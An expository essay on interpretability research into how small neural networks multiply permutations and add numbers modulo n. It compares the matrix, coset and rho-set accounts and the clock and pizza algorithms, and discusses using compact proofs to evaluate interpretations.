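A permutation is a way of rearranging things. Suppose cups A, B and C are in places 1, 2 and 3. P swaps the cups in places 1 and 2, and Q swaps the cups in places 2 and 3. P followed by Q turns ABC into BAC and then BCA, but Q followed by P gives CAB, so the order matters. Three cups have six permutations, counting "do nothing", and any two in succession have the same effect as one of the six. Mathematicians call a set like this a group and call the combining operation multiplication. They write xy for "first y, then x".

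The network receives the names of two permutations and has to name their product. It never sees any cups, only arbitrary labels. Most of the dispute concerns S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five things, which has 14,400 ordered pairs. Each hidden neuron i adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, and a ReLU replaces the sum with 0 if it is negative. The score of each possible answer z is then

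score(z) = Σᵢ uᵢ(z) × ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)],

plus a constant for each z. An interpreter has to explain the values of l, r and u.

### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(x) to each permutation x so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). If the places of three cups are the corners of an equilateral triangle, each swap is a reflection of the triangle, and the two rearrangements that move all three cups are turns of 120° and 240°. A 2 × 2 matrix describes each of these movements. Another representation, the one-dimensional "sign" representation, assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others.

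On this account, the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them, and scores each answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ undoes z. If z is the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In the triangle example, the right answer scores 2, the three answers that are off by a reflection score 0, and the two that are off by a turn score −1.

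In a network trained on S₅, traces from two representations, the sign and a four-dimensional one called "standard", accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Using only this part of the scores reduced the network's loss, the error that training minimises, by 70%. The same two representations accounted for nearly all the variation in l and r. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the hidden layer that matched the standard matrix of the product, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than giving every answer the same score.

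But they didn't explain how neurons that only add and clip could multiply four-dimensional matrices. The product's matrix accounted for only 11% of the variance in the neurons assigned to the standard representation. The matrices of the two inputs accounted for 77%, and the remaining 12% was unaccounted for. Deleting that 12% did no harm, so they suggested it was a by-product of multiplying with a ReLU. They also couldn't explain why networks learned the standard representation more often than another four-dimensional one, which should have performed better for weights of the same size.

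Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found no matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, where it only involves multiplying 1s and −1s. They noticed that each neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of some subgroup. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the main one, such as the permutations that leave the cup in place 1 where it is. Multiplying all its members by one fixed permutation gives a coset, such as all the permutations that move the cup in place 1 to place 3.

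A neuron can use cosets to test whether the product moves the cup in place 1 to place 3. The first permutation, y, moves that cup to some place, and the second, x, brings a cup from some place to place 3. The product passes the test exactly when these two places are the same. Suppose r is −2, 0 or 2 when y moves the cup to place 1, 2 or 3, and l is 2, 0 or −2 when x brings a cup from place 1, 2 or 3. Then r + l is zero only if the places match. For P followed by Q, both places are 2 and the sum is 0. For Q followed by P, the sum is −2 − 2 = −4, which the ReLU also turns into 0. A second neuron with the signs reversed outputs 4 for Q followed by P, so both neurons output 0 only when the product passes. When either neuron's output is positive, the output weights favour answers that move the cup elsewhere, and enough tests of this kind leave only one answer.

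In 228 networks trained on S₅ or S₆, Stander and colleagues found that over 99% of neurons were at least somewhat concentrated on cosets, and most were almost perfectly constant within each one. Removing the unconcentrated neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. They also showed that the matrix account had fitted the scores so well because a network that counts how many cosets the product and a candidate answer share will produce scores that correlate with the traces. The scores therefore couldn't be used to decide between the two accounts.

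### Interventions that couldn't separate them

Stander and colleagues used interventions to confirm the coset account. For example, they reasoned that the l and r values have to cancel, so reversing the sign of one should ruin the network's performance, while reversing both should do no harm. They also replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which they expected to improve performance because a single neuron could then detect any mismatch. All these predictions came true, and the researchers thought the last one didn't follow from the matrix account.

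Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, ran the same interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. (This is not the Wu team that replied to Makelov and colleagues.) Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups are the whole group and 0 alone, so these networks can't be using the coset method.

| Intervention | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
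|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two sets of input weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one set | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both sets | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The absolute value also reduced the loss in both cases. Passing these tests is weak evidence for the coset account because networks that can't use cosets also pass, although failing them would have counted against the account.

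### Corners of a shape

Wu and colleagues also found a gap in the coset account that no intervention had exposed. The account allows any three different numbers as the l values in the cup example, provided the r values cancel them, and it puts only loose limits on the output weights. Some networks that fit these limits would perform poorly. The account also doesn't explain why each neuron uses a single representation, since a function that is constant on cosets can mix several.

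Wu and colleagues' account combines the two earlier ones. They call a finite set of vectors a ρ-set if the matrices of a representation permute it, as rotations and reflections permute the corners of a triangle. For the standard representation of S₅, the ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. For the permutations of four objects, the points they extracted from a network's weights formed a tetrahedron.

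Each neuron is responsible for a pair of corners, b and b′, and tests whether the product moves b′ to b. Its weights are

l(x) = b·ρ(x)a,  r(y) = −a·ρ(y)b′,  u(z) = −b·ρ(z)b′,

up to scale, where a is one fixed vector that all the neurons for that set share. The ReLU therefore receives the difference in "height" between two corners, measured along the direction of a. The values 2, 0 and −2 in the cup example are the heights of a triangle's three corners. They have to add up to zero, because the corners are centred on the origin. The output weights are no longer free either. If the corners are one unit from the centre, u is −1 for answers that move b′ to b and ½ for all others.

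With nine neurons, one for each ordered pair of corners, the right answer in the cup example scores 4, and the five wrong answers score 1, 1, −2, −2 and −2. These scores are the same whichever two permutations the network receives, because they depend only on how the candidate answer differs from the right one. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance.

The account also explains several earlier puzzles. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five members, so a complete set of neurons needs 5² = 25. The smallest ρ-set for the other four-dimensional representation has ten members, so it needs 100. Wu and colleagues report that the size of the smallest set predicts the order in which networks prefer all of S₅'s representations. The account also predicts the effect of replacing the ReLU with an absolute value. A ReLU computes (s + |s|)/2, and the s terms cancel when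 summed over all pairs of corners, so switching to |s| doubles the activity and makes the network more confident.

Wu and colleagues' description of a single set of input weights adds nothing to the earlier accounts, because they prove that a function belongs to a ρ-set in their sense exactly when it uses one representation and is constant on cosets. Their new claims are about how l, r and u relate to each other and how the neurons work together. These claims failed in 45 of the 100 networks they trained on S₅, where either the vector a varied between neurons or some pairs of corners were missing. Both earlier descriptions held for all 100. Wu and colleagues don't fully understand how those 45 networks work.

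### Turning an interpretation into a proof

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts using compact proofs, a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The method is meant to prove that a network is right on at least a certain share of all inputs. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Claiming only that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation and is useless. A good interpretation should make it possible to prove a high minimum accuracy with little computation.

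For the permutation networks, the proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network whose weights are exactly what the interpretation says they should be.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads the best wrong answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most that the differences between the real and idealised weights could reduce this lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

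In the cup example, the lead is 4 − 1 = 3. If the differences in weights can reduce it by at most 2, the real network must answer correctly. If they could reduce it by 3.5, the proof doesn't count that input as correct, even if the network gets it right. A false interpretation therefore can't produce a guarantee above the true accuracy.

The better account gives an idealised network closer to the real one, which leaves a smaller possible reduction in step 3. Its symmetry also makes the lead the same for every input, so step 2 needs only one run of the idealised network. With m neurons and n group elements, checking every input takes a number of operations proportional to mn³, while the proof takes a number proportional to mn².

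| Method, 100 networks trained on S₅ | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Proof from ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Proof from cosets | 0% | not reported |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and close to zero for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many were the networks with a varying a or missing pairs. Trying to write the proof therefore revealed a gap in their understanding that they would have missed if they had relied on accurate predictions of the output.

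Gross and colleagues had earlier tested the method on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They interpreted the network as attending more to larger numbers and copying what it attends to. Since attention takes a weighted average, they could prove that the network is right on a sequence whenever it is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers. To save more work, they replaced the attention scores with a simple pattern that depends only on a number's size.

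| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check the simpler sequences | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also simplify the calculations | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | 34.9% | 2 million |

The guarantees tended to be higher for networks whose attention was closer to the assumed pattern, which supports the idea that a more faithful account gives a tighter bound.

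### What the proofs leave open

The last two rows of that table also show why a low bound is weak evidence against an account. Both rows cover the same networks and the same interpretation, but the guarantee doubled because Gross and colleagues found a better way to add up the errors. Wu and colleagues likewise accept that their coset proof may have been looser than necessary, so its 0% bound doesn't refute the observation that neurons are constant on cosets. A proof has to allow for the worst combination of errors, and when Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, that worst case was so much larger than the actual error that the guarantee became worthless. This problem will probably be worse in networks with many layers.

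A high bound is much better evidence, because the idealised network must be both accurate and close to the real one. But it doesn't show that no other account would have worked. Two interpreters who describe the same idealised weights in different words will get the same bound. A proof also might not single out one of the thousands of perfect explanations that exhaustive searches found for tiny logic networks, since several could yield equally good guarantees.

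The reported times, such as 0.75 seconds, also exclude the work of finding the interpretation. Wu and colleagues used an automated procedure with an unreliable step, ran it several times for each network and kept the result with the highest bound. Choosing the result this way can't make the guarantee false, but the runs add to the time needed to understand a network. Their bounds cover only whether the top answer is right, and their attempts to bound the loss gave nothing useful. The method also needs a precise definition of a right answer, which exists for permutations but not for most of what a language model does.

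### Clocks and pizzas

Addition modulo n, where numbers wrap round as on a clock face, is multiplication in an especially simple group. Nanda and others had earlier found that a transformer places each number a on a circle at an angle wa, where w is a whole number of turns divided by n, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this the clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*, and Chughtai and colleagues treat it as a special case of their matrix account.

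Zhong and colleagues found that a similar transformer with constant attention does something else. It averages the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside it:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The direction of this point depends on the sum a + b, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the circle the point is in, as if the circle were a pizza. But the point's distance from the centre depends on a − b. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 is 0.87 of the way from the centre to the edge, while the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both exactly at the centre, although their sums are different. The network compensates by using several circles with different values of w, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle aren't opposite on another. With one circle its accuracy was 32.8%,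 and with three it was 91.4%.

The clock algorithm scores a candidate answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), and the pizza algorithm's score is this multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Zhong and colleagues used this difference and two others to tell the algorithms apart.

| Measurement | Constant attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of nudging each input | 99.4% | 33.4% |
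| Variation in the right answer's score that a − b doesn't explain (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |

In the pizza algorithm, slightly changing either input has a similar effect because only their sum matters, whereas the clock algorithm multiplies the inputs, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. For the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the scores from each circle, and the clock formula for about 75%. Someone who knew only the clock formula might have accepted 75% as a good fit and dismissed the rest as noise, much as Chughtai and colleagues set aside the 12% they couldn't explain.

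### A common algorithm for modular addition

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and ordinary feedforward networks all carry out one abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which gives the conditions under which remainders determine a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and only 10 is in both.

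A prime modulus has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate ones. The activity of most neurons they studied follows a wave around the circle of numbers. Modulo 66, a wave with 11 cycles has exactly the same value at 0, 6, 12 and so on, which form a coset. Modulo 67, its value changes slightly from each of those numbers to the next, and the neuron fires on a run of nearby members of the sequence. Several waves with different frequencies together pick out the answer.

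The account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that m random frequencies give the right answer a lead of more than δm with probability at least p if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2p)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

With δ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, five frequencies are enough for addition modulo 59, and nine are enough modulo 5,900. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. The team also replaced the first-layer neurons with fitted waves, usually without losing accuracy. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network ends up with.

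These results are good evidence that the networks have a lot in common. The claim about approximate cosets adds less than it seems to, because the definition allows a run of almost any length, and a neuron whose activity follows a wave will fire on an approximate coset almost automatically. The wave shape and the number of frequencies provide most of the evidence, since they could have turned out otherwise. The earlier distinction remains even if the networks share a common algorithm. Only the pizza's scores depend strongly on a − b, so someone predicting which sums a network is likely to get wrong needs to know which algorithm it uses.

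McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks use approximate cosets for every group. They rely on Stander and colleagues' result for permutations and don't discuss Wu and colleagues' later account. They acknowledge that they haven't tested the many groups between these two extremes.

### Simplicity and other virtues

Philosophers often suggest that when several accounts fit the evidence, we should prefer the one with the most explanatory virtues, such as simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this idea to interpretability in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025). They argue that compact proofs test several virtues at once. The size of the guarantee measures accuracy and the cost of the proof measures simplicity. Precise explanations allow tighter bounds, and an explanation generally has to describe causes and mechanisms to give any useful bound at all. (Jaburi also worked on the permutation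 proofs, so this isn't an outside assessment.)

The permutation dispute supports the emphasis on precision. The matrix account is the easiest to state, in three short steps, but it is short partly because it leaves out the hard part, which is how the neurons carry out the step "multiply the matrices". The ρ-set account takes longer to state but makes the proof shorter because it specifies every weight.

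Simplicity is harder to use, because there are several ways to measure it. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to tend to learn representations with fewer dimensions, but the networks often didn't. The number of neurons a representation requires was a better predictor of which ones they learned. Researchers therefore had to discover which measure was relevant to these networks, and couldn't have chosen it by judging which description looked neatest. Even with an agreed measure, researchers must weigh simplicity against accuracy. In the experiment with four numbers, one proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy and takes 34 million operations, while another guarantees 70.2% and takes 2 million. The framework's use of proofs doesn't determine how much accuracy to give up for a simpler proof.

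Whether a simpler account is more likely to be true is a separate question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Explanatory View Hypothesis, that networks contain implicit explanations, doesn't by itself imply that those explanations are simple. There is a more specific reason to expect some simplicity in permutation networks, because training penalised large weights, and the networks in which all neurons shared the vector a had smaller weights and lower loss than those in which it varied. Wu and colleagues suggest that the others got stuck in poor solutions. An interpreter could therefore reasonably start by expecting a shared vector, but without checking the weights would be wrong about a substantial minority of networks.

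Unification has a similar weakness, since any two accounts will agree if described vaguely enough. Wu and colleagues unified the matrix and coset accounts by adding detail, and their account made new predictions about weights, some of which failed. McCracken and colleagues unified the clock and pizza accounts by leaving detail out. Their account covers more networks, but it can't predict whether a new network will have trouble adding 1 and 7 on a 12-hour clock.
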